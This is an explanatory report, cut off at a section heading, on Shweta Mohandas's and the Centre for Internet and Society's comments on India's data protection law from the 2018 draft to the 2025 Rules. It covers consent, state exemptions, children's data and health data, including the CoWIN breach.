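# Shweta Mohandas on Indian data protection law and its bearing on AI

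## Mohandas, the Centre for Internet and Society, and India's data protection law

India's general law on personal data is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the Act). It governs when companies and public bodies may collect and use digital information about people, what duties they have to those people, and what penalties they face for violating it. The law went through five years of drafts, and the government then took more than two years to issue the detailed regulations, the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 (the Rules). Most of the obligations take effect only in May 2027.

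Shweta Mohandas has commented on India's data protection law since its first draft. She is a researcher at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit, and a June 2023 byline lists her as a policy officer working on AI and privacy. Her name also appears on a March 2025 CIS submission, *Comments and feedback to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (Bedi, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), which gives no job titles.

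In *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2018), CIS says it works on privacy, freedom of expression, accessibility, access to knowledge, intellectual property and openness. Before the drafting began, it had sat on an expert committee on privacy under Justice A. P. Shah, and the expert report that accompanied the first draft cited its work several times.

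A data principal is the person the data is about; if that person is a child, the term includes the parent or guardian. A data fiduciary is the company or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A hospital that keeps patient records is a data fiduciary and each patient is a data principal, while a firm that only stores the records on the hospital's instructions is a data processor. The word "fiduciary" suggests someone bound to act in another's interest. In its 2018 submission, CIS asked for a clause that explicitly stated this duty, but the Act uses the word without one.

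A significant data fiduciary is one the government has singled out for extra duties. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an official summary, lists independent audits, impact assessments, stricter checks on new or sensitive technologies and, in some cases, local storage of certain data. The draft Rules left the government to name these fiduciaries in later notifications, and Bedi and colleagues objected that smaller organisations could not tell whether they needed to prepare.

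### The Puttaswamy test

The push for a statute came from the courts. In 2017, in *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. The court also asked the government to frame a "robust regime for data protection". The Indian organisation IT for Change quotes this request in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill*.

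The state may restrict the right only if it meets all three conditions. *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020) lists these as the existence of a law, a legitimate state aim, and proportionality.

A ministry circular ordering phone companies to hand over their customers' location records would fail if no statute gave the ministry that power, however good the reason for the order. Sinha and colleagues read the requirement for a law strictly, to mean that the law must come from Parliament and an executive order is not enough.

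A statute that let ministers read the private messages of journalists who had criticised them would not meet the requirement of a legitimate state aim, because protecting ministers from criticism is not one. The CIS submission connects this requirement with the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary state action. On that reading, a law that gives officials discretion over people's privacy must also give them clear guidelines for using it.

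Proportionality is the hardest of the three to apply. The submission takes the components of the test from *Modern Dental College*, a 2016 Supreme Court case about medical colleges. A measure must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable way of reaching it, there must be no less restrictive alternative that would work equally well, and the effect on the person must not be disproportionate. A statute requiring every bus passenger to register fingerprints to help the city catch fare dodgers would fail. Collecting fares is a legitimate goal, but ticket inspectors can do it without a fingerprint database.

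### From the 2018 draft to the Rules

A committee of experts under Justice B. N. Srikrishna wrote the 2018 draft, the first version of the law. It rested on informed consent and on purpose limitation, the rule that a body may use data only for the purpose it collected them for. It proposed a Data Protection Authority with wide powers of its own. The government would have to bring the law into operation within twelve months of enactment and set up the Authority within three months after that. Nearly all the remaining provisions would take effect eighteen months after the law came into operation.

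The government introduced its own text, the 2019 Bill, in the lower house of Parliament on 11 December 2019. Its main change was to shift power from the Authority to the central government. The government, rather than the Authority, would decide on new categories of sensitive personal data. It could also name social media companies as significant data fiduciaries and exempt its own agencies by written order. The Bill dropped the timetable. Sinha and colleagues counted 25 provisions that the Bill left to government rules and another 19 left to the Authority's regulations, so much of the law would still be unwritten when Parliament passed it. The Bill also introduced a sandbox for AI, a scheme for trying out technology under relaxed rules.

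A Joint Parliamentary Committee studied the Bill for two years and submitted its report, with a rewritten text, on 17 December 2021. Bedi and Mohandas (2022), in *Comments and recommendations on the Data Protection Bill, 2021*, found only one major revision in the new text, which was that it also covered non-personal data. The committee thought it impossible to separate personal from non-personal data, and it removed the word "Personal" from the title. Some smaller changes were also important. The Authority now had to follow government directions on every matter, not only on questions of policy as in the 2019 Bill. But the committee also added the attorney general and an independent expert to a selection panel that had consisted entirely of members of the executive.

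The government withdrew the 2019 and 2021 Bills after several groups objected, according to Chambers' *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill*, and published a new text on 18 November 2022. This draft made the biggest changes in the series. It covered only digital personal data, dropped the separate class of sensitive personal data, and replaced the Authority with a Data Protection Board. It also introduced "deemed consent", which treats people as having agreed in certain cases without asking them. Mohandas and Bedi (2023), in *Comments and recommendations to the Digital Data Protection Bill 2022*, pointed out that the draft left the government to decide later on the Board's size, membership, terms of service and even its functions. They welcomed the end of the general requirement to keep data in India, but had a reservation about health and defence data.

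The Act, dated 11 August 2023, kept most of that design. It replaced deemed consent with a list of "certain legitimate uses". It also allows transfers abroad to any country except those the government names, whereas the 2022 draft would have allowed them only to named countries.

The Rules set out the details, such as what a consent notice must contain and whom a company must tell about a data breach. The Act empowers the ministry to write them. The ministry published a draft on 3 January 2025, sixteen months after the Act according to Outlook India's *Explained*, and notified the final version on 14 November 2025.

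| Version | Date | Main change | CIS submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | July 2018 | First full text, with a strong Authority and a timetable | Sinha and colleagues, 28 July 2018 |
| 2019 Bill | 11 December 2019 | Powers move from the Authority to the government | Sinha and colleagues, 20 February 2020 |
| 2021 Bill | 17 December 2021 | Non-personal data included | Bedi and Mohandas, 14 February 2022 |
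| 2022 draft | 18 November 2022 | New text for digital personal data; Board replaces Authority | Mohandas and Bedi, 17 December 2022 |
| The Act | 11 August 2023 | "Legitimate uses" replace deemed consent | None in this series |
| The Rules | Draft 3 January 2025; final 14 November 2025 | Working detail and phased start | Bedi and colleagues, on the draft, posted 6 March 2025 |

### The submissions and their authors

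A consultation submission is a written reply to a draft law. A ministry or parliamentary committee publishes the draft and sets a deadline, and companies, associations, researchers and private citizens send comments. The replies have no legal force, and the drafters may ignore them. CIS was one of many contributors on the draft Rules, for which the ministry received 6,915 inputs. The Press Information Bureau credits these inputs with "a key role" in the final text but does not link specific changes to specific comments, so the influence of a single submission is very hard to establish.

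The CIS documents mostly go through a draft clause by clause, state an objection and often propose new wording. The 2018 draft, for instance, defined personal data in terms of a person's characteristics, traits or attributes. Sinha and colleagues feared that this definition would miss an identity number stored without any such information, even though a company could use the number to track someone. They wrote a replacement that covered identifiers. Legal argument from a draft's wording can expose a gap like this, but it is weaker evidence of how often companies would exploit it.

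Only Mohandas is named as an author of all five. Pallavi Bedi has co-written every one from 2020 onwards. Amber Sinha and Elonnai Hickok co-wrote the first two, with Arindrajit Basu in 2018 and Tanaya Rajwade in 2020. The other three authors in 2025 were Vipul Kharbanda, Anubha Sinha and Isha Suri.

Some text is reused across the five documents, none of which identifies who wrote which part. Bedi and Mohandas present their 2022 comments as a revision of those of 2020, so some passages published under their two names first appeared under five. A paragraph about a failed tribunal for cyber fraud appears in the 2020 submission and again, almost word for word, in the December 2022 comments. The Centre for Internet and Society (2022) presents the December 2022 comments as its own in their title, but its page for them carries a notice that opinions belong to the individual authors unless the page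 states or implies otherwise.

Mohandas put her name to these positions over seven years, but crediting her with originating any of them would be a guess. The exception is her 2024 article on digital health, which she wrote alone.

### What is in force in December 2026

The Act is taking effect in three stages, although the Press Information Bureau described the notification of the Rules as the Act's "full operationalisation".

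The definitions and the provisions that create the Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025. An amendment concerning personal information in government records also took effect that month. It changes the Right to Information Act 2005, the law under which citizens request those records.

*DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) reports that Rule 4 took effect on 13 November 2026. The rule lets companies apply to register as consent managers, which run platforms where people can give, review and withdraw consent to many data fiduciaries in one place.

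The main duties take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. (Both dates imply a count from 13 November 2025, one day before the official notification date.) These duties cover notice and consent, security safeguards, breach reports, the protection of children's data, the rights to correction and erasure, and the additional obligations of significant data fiduciaries. The penalties, which run up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for failing to keep data reasonably secure, also take effect then. Until then, a data principal cannot use the Act to make a company erase her data, and companies remain under less extensive rules made in 2011 under the Information Technology Act.

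The law will have taken three years and nine months to go from enactment to full effect. The 2018 draft allowed at most two and a half years. CIS had asked for a fixed timetable in 2020 and again in 2022. It had also asked for time to prepare before penalties began, which the phased start gives companies.

Sinha and colleagues warned in 2020 that a law with no deadline for setting up its regulator might end up with a regulator in name only. They cited the Cyber Appellate Tribunal, which the government established in 2006. It was virtually defunct after its last chairperson retired in 2011, and the government merged it into another tribunal in 2017. The warning has held up well so far. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board on 6 May 2026, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November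 (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). By then consent managers could apply to the Board, though it had no chairperson or members. Chaudhary (2026) noted in August, in *India's Data Protection Board*, that courts had begun to refer litigants to it.

The government adjusted the law once in 2026, through a Removal of Difficulties Order, which lets it settle practical problems without going back to Parliament. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), the order clarifies consent for children and people with disabilities, and the duty to audit data. Rule 4 still took effect on schedule the following month.

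A Supreme Court challenge could do more. The Digital News Publishers Association, which represents the digital arms of 21 large news organisations, has asked the court to strike down nine provisions of the Act and three of the Rules. It mainly objects that the Act, unlike earlier versions, does not exempt journalism, so a reporter might need consent from the official she is investigating. The publishers also doubt the independence of a Board whose members the executive selects, an objection CIS had raised against the 2022 draft. Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026) reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, denied intending to curb press freedom and invited editors to talks.

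On 27 October 2026 the court asked the government to respond to the petition and to a request to suspend the disputed provisions in the meantime, according to Business Standard's *DPDP Act could hamper investigative journalism, DNPA tells Supreme Court* (2026). The court did not suspend the provisions at that stage, and it listed the case for 17 November alongside other pending petitions. An order granting the request would suspend them regardless of the timetable.

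## Consent, and what the state may do without it

Clause 11 of the 2019 Bill required a data fiduciary to obtain a person's consent by the time it began processing her data. Sinha and colleagues thought this demanded too much foresight. Someone signing up for a service can judge the use the company describes that day, but she cannot know what it will do with her data in three years, when it may have linked the service to several others.

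The law would also have required companies to send periodic notifications about important processing. The CIS authors replied that a person would learn of a new use without being asked whether she agrees to it. Suppose a food delivery app starts selling its customers' order histories to an insurer. A customer who wants the deliveries but objects to the sale must either accept it or withdraw her consent and stop using the app.

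The Srikrishna committee suggested consent dashboards, where people could review their permissions and companies would ask again before any new processing. Sinha and colleagues expected these to take a long time to build and to explain to the public, and they wanted minimum protections in the law itself. They proposed that a company must seek fresh consent for every purpose it had not stated at the start, and that a person could refuse any use not directly related to the service without losing the service.

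The obvious objection is consent fatigue, the tendency to click "agree" without reading after too many requests. The authors acknowledged this but answered that the choice should still be the user's. Their own evidence somewhat weakens that answer. They cited research, including a 2019 study of Indian fintech companies by Mohandas and Aayush Rathi, to show that privacy policies are too long and legalistic for users to understand. People who cannot get through one such notice are unlikely to consider repeated ones carefully.

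The fresh-consent rule is also hard to reconcile with their proposal on purpose limitation, which would allow further uses "compatible" with the original one, judged partly by what the person would reasonably expect. A pharmacy that used delivery addresses to warn customers about a recalled medicine would probably pass that test, but the fresh-consent rule would still require it to ask first. Their proposals left open which rule should prevail.

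### Consent under the Act

The Act provides much of what they asked for. Section 6 of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) requires consent that is free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. Consent covers only the purpose in the notice and only the data necessary for that purpose. In the Act's own example, a telemedicine app asks for a user's phone contacts and she agrees. Her consent to share them has no effect, because the app does not need them to provide telemedicine. This rule protects even people who click without reading, whereas repeated requests for consent would not. A company that wants to use data for a new purpose will also need to give a new notice and get new consent, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

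Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it, but the person who withdraws bears the consequences. A shopping app, for example, may stop taking that customer's orders. The Act does not explicitly say that a company must keep serving someone who refuses an optional use of their data. Its requirement that consent be "unconditional" suggests so, but the Board or the courts will have to decide.

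A company could still describe its purpose very broadly at the outset. Sinha and colleagues wanted official guidance to say that phrases such as "marketing purposes" or "future research" are usually too vague. Rule 3 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's final *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* requires a specific description of the goods, services or uses involved, but gives no examples of wording that is too vague.

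People who consented before the Act takes effect get less protection. The company does not have to ask them again, even though they consented under the weaker 2011 rules. It may keep processing their data until they withdraw consent, but must send them a notice "as soon as it is reasonably practicable". In its comments on the draft Rules, the Centre for Internet and Society objected that this phrase set no clear deadline, and the final Rules do not set one either.

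### Thinner notices and deemed consent

The 2019 Bill listed in detail what a notice must contain. The 2022 draft replaced the list with a short requirement for an itemised notice. In its December comments, the Centre for Internet and Society (2022) argued that without the list, companies might unknowingly omit something important and then face a penalty, while people would have to find out for themselves how a company used their data. The Centre also asked for notices in both English and an Indian language, rather than one or the other as the draft allowed, because people cannot give informed consent based on a notice they cannot read.

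Section 5 of the Act requires the notice to explain how to withdraw consent, raise a grievance and complain to the Board. It keeps the "or" in the language requirement, although the reader appears to choose the language. In 2020, Sinha and colleagues wanted companies to have to spell out what happens if a person refuses or withdraws consent, but the section does not require this.

PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* lists the cases of deemed consent in the 2022 draft: functions under a law, state services and benefits, medical emergencies, employment, and public interest purposes such as national security and fraud prevention. In its comments, CIS called deemed consent a new name for processing without consent. It pointed out that the person would receive no notice, and that the draft did not specify whether she could withdraw consent or had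 the same rights as someone who had agreed.

Section 7 of the Act lists nine "legitimate uses" instead. One of them still resembles deemed consent. It covers data that a person volunteers for a particular purpose, provided she has not indicated that she objects. A pharmacy customer who gives her number and asks for a receipt by text message has agreed to the text message in all but form. The other eight uses cover:

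- state benefits, services and licences
- state functions under any law, and national security
- legal duties to disclose information to the state
- court orders
- medical emergencies
- epidemics
- disasters and breakdowns of public order
- employment

The Act allows nine uses of personal data without consent. If a data principal volunteered her data, she can end its use by saying so, and she can ask to see, correct or erase the data. For the other eight uses, she has these rights only if she had also consented. An employee whose company processes her data without her consent to protect trade secrets therefore cannot use the Act to see or correct it. Section 5 requires notice only when consent is requested, so none of the nine uses requires it. The Rules partly fill this gap for state benefits by requiring the public body to inform the person and give her a contact.

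The Act's new list is narrower in one respect. It omits a ground in the 2022 draft, which deemed people to have consented to processing for "preventing dissemination of false statements of fact". PRS Legislative Research had questioned the need for this ground, since a false statement may not be an offence under any law.

### Children

All versions of the law treat everyone under 18 as a child whose parent must consent. Bedi and Mohandas objected that this treats a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, although Indian criminal law and child labour law distinguish by age. They preferred something like Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use.

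The Srikrishna committee conceded that 18 might be too high an age for consenting to data processing, given how children develop, but chose it to match the age for signing contracts. The United States and Britain set the age at 13. The Act keeps 18, though the government may lower it for a company whose processing of children's data is "verifiably safe".

By 2025 the Centre for Internet and Society had turned to the checks on age and parental consent. It warned that platforms might have to verify every user's age, which would end anonymous access, and that parents might have to hand over more data than necessary. It proposed taking children's data out of the Act and writing a separate law on children's digital rights. The concern about the checks is sound. The final Rule 10 requires a company to confirm that the person claiming to be a parent is an identifiable adult, but not that this adult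 is the child's parent. However, the proposal for a separate law is only a sentence long, and children would lose the Act's ban on tracking and targeted advertising unless the new law was ready first.

### Benefits and services without consent

Clause 12 of the 2019 Bill let the state process personal data without consent when necessary to provide a service or benefit, or to issue a certificate, licence or permit. The function had to be "authorised by law". Sinha and colleagues opposed a blanket exemption for all public services. They wanted the regulator or the government to specify which services qualified, and the processing to be proportionate as well as necessary, in line with the Puttaswamy test.

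The argument predates the submission. Hours after the 2018 draft appeared, Amber Sinha published an article calling the equivalent clause a "carte-blanche" for the state. His former colleague Pranesh Prakash replied that Sinha had overlooked the word "necessary", which limits what the state may do. Prakash added that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an equivalent ground, and that the Indian clause was perhaps stricter. Sinha (2022) reported the exchange, accepted both points as factually correct and kept his view of the clause.

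He had two reasons. The first was that "authorised by law" applied to the state's function, not to the particular use of data. If a statute authorised a welfare programme, officials could build a database of residents to support it without a law that mentioned the database. The second concerned the word "necessary". Indian courts have said little about it, and the Supreme Court has read it as requiring a "reasonable relation" to the purpose of the legislation. The European Court of Human Rights applies a stricter test, a pressing social need, so the same word may restrain a European government more than an Indian one. Clause 12 also did not require officials to intrude as little as possible or to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefit.

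Prakash's reply shows that Clause 12 had a limit. Sinha's answer shows that the limit might be weak, though he perhaps makes too much of the missing word "proportionate", because a court would apply the Puttaswamy test to the state whether or not the statute repeated it. The omission matters more in ordinary cases that never reach a court, where an official looks to the statute to decide how much data to collect.

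The official committees defended the clause on other grounds. The Srikrishna committee reasoned that a person who needs a benefit only the state provides cannot really refuse, so asking for her consent is meaningless. This is persuasive for subsidised food, but it is a reason to protect her in some other way. Sinha found it inexplicable that the committee responded to her weak position by removing consent altogether. PRS Legislative Research noted that the reasoning does not extend to commercial services. Under the 2022 draft, a state-owned bank could have processed data without consent while its private competitors would have needed it.

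The Joint Parliamentary Committee relied on a passage in the *Puttaswamy* judgment that lists the allocation of resources for human development among legitimate state interests. Sinha did not dispute this. Such an interest meets the requirement of a legitimate aim but does not establish proportionality.

The Act has since weakened Prakash's argument, because section 7 does not use the word "necessary" for state benefits or functions. The Rules restore it for benefits in the Second Schedule, which limits the state to the data necessary for the purpose. No similar standard applies to the next item in section 7, which covers "any function under any law". A department that found the benefit standards inconvenient could try to rely on that item instead.

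The provision on benefits also allows the kind of reuse that the 2020 submission opposed. The Act gives the example of a pregnant woman who consents to the use of her data for a maternity programme. The government may then use the data, without asking her, to check whether she qualifies for any other prescribed benefit. Rule 5 also allows benefits to be based on executive policy, which loosens the requirement of a function "authorised by law".

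### Exempting whole agencies

Clause 35 of the 2019 Bill, which let the government exempt its agencies by written order, went further than Clause 12. An exemption could cover the whole law, so an agency could be freed from the duties to keep data secure and report breaches, as well as the need for consent.

| Version | Source of the exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | A law made by Parliament | Processing must follow the procedure in that law and be necessary and proportionate |
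| 2019 Bill | Written government order | Government considers it "necessary or expedient"; safeguards left to later rules |
| 2021 Bill | Written government order | As in 2019, but the procedure must be "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate" |
| 2022 draft | Government notification | Proportionality requirement removed |
| The Act, section 17(2)(a) | Government notification | Must serve a listed interest, such as state security or public order |

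Sinha and colleagues argued that Clause 35 failed the Puttaswamy test's requirement for a law because it relied on executive orders. They cited the Supreme Court's 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, for the principle that an executive notification cannot justify an intrusion on privacy. This is the weakest part of their case. The government could reply that its order would rest on a power granted by Parliament. An exemption also gives an agency no new power to collect data, so the agency would still need separate legal authority.

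Their objection to unguided discretion is stronger. The Bill's permitted aims were legitimate enough, since they came from the constitutional limits on free speech. But the Bill left the procedure and safeguards to later rules, and the clause listing the subjects for those rules mentioned neither.

Clause 35 looks hardest to defend on proportionality. It could exempt an entire agency, whatever the task, even though the 2018 draft had already offered a less restrictive alternative that kept the duties of fair processing and data security even for national security work. An intelligence agency may need to hide an investigation from its target, but that does not justify storing the files carelessly. The submission proposed that a judge review each exemption order in advance, and that audits and breach reports continue. Clause 35 did not provide even the level of review required by India's telephone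 interception rules, under which a review committee must meet at least every two months.

The parliamentary committee responded in 2021 by adding the words "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". Bedi and Mohandas welcomed the addition but noted that this standard applied only to how an exempt agency processed data, not to the government's decision to exempt it. Several committee members dissented, and one, Manish Tiwari, wanted a court to decide on exemptions.

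Some exemption is easy to justify because consent is meaningless in covert work, as PRS Legislative Research accepted. Britain also exempts national security from much of its data protection law, but a separate British statute requires a warrant, approved by a Judicial Commissioner, for the bulk use of personal datasets. The Srikrishna committee also expected a separate law to limit Indian agencies, but India has not passed one. PRS warned that, without limits, an agency could combine records from across government into a "360-degree profile" of a citizen.

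The government's general defence, given by the Press Information Bureau, is that the Act and Rules place "equal weight on individual rights and lawful data processing". That may fairly describe the rules for companies, but it does not explain why an exempt agency should have no duties under the Act.

Section 17(2)(a) is broader than Clause 35 in some ways. It omits the 2021 wording on procedure, and it exempts the central government's use of records received from an exempt agency. Under section 17(4), no public body, exempt or not, has to erase data that has served its purpose.

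### Demands for information

Rule 22 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, published for public consultation* (2025) let the central government demand information from any data fiduciary or online intermediary for purposes listed in a schedule. The government could also order the company to keep the demand secret.

The Centre for Internet and Society called this an "omnibus" power that ignored necessity and proportionality. It also pointed out that section 36 of the Act, which grants the power, does not mention secrecy. The Centre accepted that some demands must stay confidential, but wanted a supervisory body to check whether the secrecy was lawful. It overstated the problem slightly by writing as if the government could silence a company about any request, when the draft allowed this only where disclosure was likely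 to harm India's sovereignty, integrity or security. But the government would judge that likelihood itself, and people cannot challenge a demand they never learn about.

The final Rules keep this power as Rule 23. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* compares the two versions and finds no substantive change. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology added no supervisory body. The listed purposes include national security and "any function under any law", a broad phrase also found in section 7. For security demands, the officer who signs can come from an agency that the government has exempted under section 17(2)(a). That agency can then obtain data from a private company without owing the people concerned any duty under the Act.

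Rule 8(3) of the final Rules was not in the draft, so CIS had no chance to comment on it. It requires every data fiduciary to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least one year, so that they are available for the purposes for which the state may demand information. In the Rules' example, a customer buys an e-book and then deletes her account, but the platform must still keep her order details and the related logs for a year from the purchase. The Act requires companies to erase data when a person withdraws her consent, unless a law requires them to keep it, as Rule 8(3) now does for almost all of them. From May 2027, a person will be able to stop a company from using her data for its own purposes, but the company will have to keep the data for up to a year in case the state demands it.

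## Health data and other sensitive data

Before 2022, the rules in force and every draft of the new law gave some kinds of personal data stricter protection because disclosing them can do lasting damage. Naithani (2024), in *Protecting healthcare privacy*, cites a 1998 Supreme Court case about a man whose marriage was called off after a hospital disclosed that he was HIV-positive. The court held that doctors must keep patients' information confidential but may disclose it when someone else's health is at risk.

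The 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act list medical records and physical and mental health conditions as sensitive personal data, which a company needs consent to collect. The rules bind only companies and other commercial or professional bodies, so they do not cover government health programmes. Health data held by a company keeps this special status until the Digital Personal Data Protection Act replaces the rules in May 2027.

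The 2018, 2019 and 2021 versions kept the category, which included health, genetic, biometric and financial data. A data fiduciary generally needed explicit consent to process such data and could not infer consent from a person's behaviour. Employers could process ordinary data without consent for some purposes, such as recruitment, but not sensitive data. Under the 2018 draft, the state could process ordinary data without consent to provide a service if this was "necessary", but sensitive data only if this was "strictly necessary".

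The 2022 draft dropped the separate category of sensitive data, and the Act did not restore it. In its comments on the draft, the Centre for Internet and Society said the reason for the change was unclear. It also noted that the draft kept wording from the older texts that let people ask which "categories" of their data a company had shared, although the draft now recognised only one.

For consent, the loss is smaller than it looks, because the Act requires a clear affirmative action for all personal data, which is close to the old standard for sensitive data. The exception for data that people volunteer, which worries Naithani, covers only the purpose for which they volunteered it. A clinic that receives a photo of a rash with a request for an appointment can use the photo to arrange one, but not to advertise skin cream.

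The change to the rules on employment data is more serious. Section 7 of the Act lets an employer process any personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment". A company that learned of a worker's psychiatric prescriptions through its health insurance scheme could try to rely on this provision when deciding whether to promote her. The earlier versions would have required her explicit consent.

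There is also a case for treating all data alike. Naithani notes that companies can infer illness from ordinary records, for example by guessing at depression from purchases of plus-size clothes. The earlier versions covered data that could reveal a person's health, so a clothes shop might have been unsure whether its sales records were sensitive. A single standard avoids that problem, but that is not a reason to give an employer the same access to a prescription as to a home address.

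### What counted as health data

The Act does not define health data either. The earlier versions defined it as data about a person's physical or mental health, including records of its past, present or future state. The definition also covered data collected when someone registered for or received health services, and data linking a person to a particular service, so an appointment at an HIV clinic would have counted even if the record contained no diagnosis.

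It was less clear whether the definition covered a health ID such as India's Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA) number, which links a person's records across hospitals and clinics. Mohandas and Pallavi Bedi raised the question in a February 2022 article on the 2021 Bill. The number alone reveals nothing about a person's health, but someone who has it may be able to find records that do. It might have qualified as registration data, although the health system generates the number rather than collecting it from the patient.

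In *Privacy, Policy and Preparedness and the Road Towards India's Digital Health Ecosystem*, Mohandas called the old definition a good guide despite this doubt. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published the article in its Panorama series in 2024, but its latest sources date from September 2023. She objected that health data once had stronger protection from the outset but now gets it only if the government issues a notification.

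She was referring to section 10, which lets the government name significant data fiduciaries. Indian Kanoon's *Section 10(1) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) lists the "volume and sensitivity" of the data among the factors the government may consider. The earlier versions tied protection to the data itself, so a two-doctor fertility clinic had to meet the same consent standard as a hospital chain. Section 10 instead places extra duties on the organisations the government names, and it has little reason to single out a small clinic. The government could name all healthcare providers as a class, but it doesn't have to.

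### CoWIN

Mohandas's main example is CoWIN, the government platform for booking COVID-19 vaccinations. Until walk-in registration began in June 2021, people could get an appointment only by registering on it. Many people identified themselves with their Aadhaar number. According to press reports she cites, some of them got a health ID in the process without meaning to.

She and Bedi discussed these cases in *CoWIN Breach*, which The Quint published in June 2023. They wrote that nobody had told these people about the ID or their right to opt out. People can delete the number, but Mohandas found very little information about whether this would also delete the linked data. She gives no estimate of how many people this affected.

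CoWIN also ran for about six months without a privacy policy, until the Delhi High Court ordered one. The new policy referred users to the Health Data Management Policy of 2020, a general document for the digital health system. The April 2022 version of that document does not mention CoWIN. *Human Rights Implications of the Digital Revolution in Health Care in India* (2022) raised similar concerns about consent and data protection on the platform, and about the exclusion of vulnerable people.

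In June 2023, news outlets reported that a Telegram bot was giving out the names, Aadhaar numbers and passport numbers of people registered on CoWIN. A user only had to enter someone's phone number. Mohandas and Bedi noted that the minister of state for information technology had acknowledged some form of breach, but that nobody had explained how or when it happened. CERT-In, the government agency that investigates such incidents, had not published its findings, so outsiders could not tell whether the fault lay in CoWIN itself.

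The two authors warned that companies could train algorithms on leaked health data without permission. They gave no example, and a list of passport numbers would be of little use for training a medical model. Their concern better fits the late 2022 attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, which compromised the data of an estimated 30 to 40 million patients.

The Act would have helped with the leak because it requires a data fiduciary to tell each affected person about a breach. The final Rules also require a detailed report to the Board within 72 hours. Bedi and Mohandas had criticised the 2021 Bill for not requiring anyone to tell patients when their health data leaked.

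The Act might not have prevented the unwanted health IDs. Officials could argue that the IDs came under its legitimate uses for epidemics or state services. The epidemic argument is weak, because people did not need a permanent ID to get a vaccine.

### Overlapping policies and overstretched hospitals

Under her second heading, policy, Mohandas describes many documents that rarely refer to one another. They begin with the National Health Policy of 2017, followed by the National Health Stack, the National Digital Health Blueprint of 2019, several versions of the Health Data Management Policy, and a 2021 consultation paper on how long to keep records. In 2022 the National Health Authority added data-sharing guidelines for PM-JAY, a public insurance scheme meant to cover 100 million families.

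Some of these documents create competing offices. The Health Data Management Policy provides for a data protection officer to make decisions about data and deal with the regulator. The PM-JAY guidelines provide for their own officer and a committee with similar responsibilities, and their privacy section does not refer to the Health Data Management Policy. A hospital that treats PM-JAY patients would have to work out which office to follow.

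Other critics found similar gaps. SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Health Data Management Policy, Version 02* noted that the original policy resembled the 2019 Bill but did not explain how the two would interact. Naithani asks which would prevail, the policy because it is specific to health or the Act because it is legislation. A hospital can often avoid the question by following the stricter rule. A patient is in a weaker position because, although the policy gives her rights that the Act lacks, such as the right to object to disclosure, its main sanction is to exclude the offender from the digital health system.

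Mohandas suggested combining the documents into one searchable collection, or listing those in effect on a public website in several Indian languages. She also wanted medical colleges to teach them. These modest proposals need no legislation and would help whether or not India passes a health data law.

Her third heading, preparedness, is about whether hospitals can do the extra work. She cites these figures:

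| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shortage in 31 government hospitals | 3,000 doctors; 21,000 nurses and support staff | February 2023 |
| Doctors per 10,000 people | 6.1 | 2021 study |
| Nurses and midwives per 10,000 people | 10.6 | 2021 study |
| Public hospital beds per 1,000 people | 0.5 | Reported July 2023 |
| Public and private hospitals | 25,778 public; 43,486 private | 2020 |
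| Active internet users | 759 million, about half the population | 2022 |
| Internet shutdowns | 84 | 2022 |

The World Health Organization's threshold is 44.5 doctors, nurses and midwives per 10,000 people, more than two and a half times India's figure. During an internet shutdown in Kashmir, people insured under a public health scheme could not access their records or use their benefits. Mohandas therefore wanted offline and paper options to remain until everyone has a working connection.

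These numbers measure a shortage of care and connectivity, not how well hospitals protect data. Mohandas infers the link between the two, but the design of the system makes her inference reasonable. There is no central database of medical records, so each provider has to store and secure its own, and a rural clinic without enough nurses is unlikely to employ a security specialist.

She also complained that the Act and the health policies required "reasonable" security without specific guidance. The final Rules partly address this. Rule 6 requires measures such as encryption or masking, access controls, activity logs and backups, but the minimum is the same for health data as for other personal data.

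### Health data in the final Rules

The final Rules create no category for health data. Their only provision specifically about healthcare exempts clinics, mental health establishments and health professionals from the ban on tracking children and from the need to get a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data. The processing must be necessary to protect the child's health. This exemption is sensible, since a doctor treating an injured child should not have to verify a parent's identity first, but it adds no protection for medical records.

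Rule 13 could matter more because it lets the government, on a committee's advice, specify data that significant data fiduciaries must keep in India. In 2022, CIS asked for sector-specific limits on sending health data abroad, and the government could use this power to impose them. The Rules do not name health data or any other kind, and the power would not apply to a hospital or app that the government had not designated as a significant data fiduciary.

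The 2026 changes have not altered this position. The ministry issued a corrigendum to the Rules in February, according to Simpliance's *Notification regarding corrigendum to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2026), but a corrigendum normally corrects errors and does not set new policy. According to India Briefing, the Removal of Difficulties Order concerns consent and audits. No hospital will have the duties of a significant data fiduciary before May 2027.

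### Three roundtables

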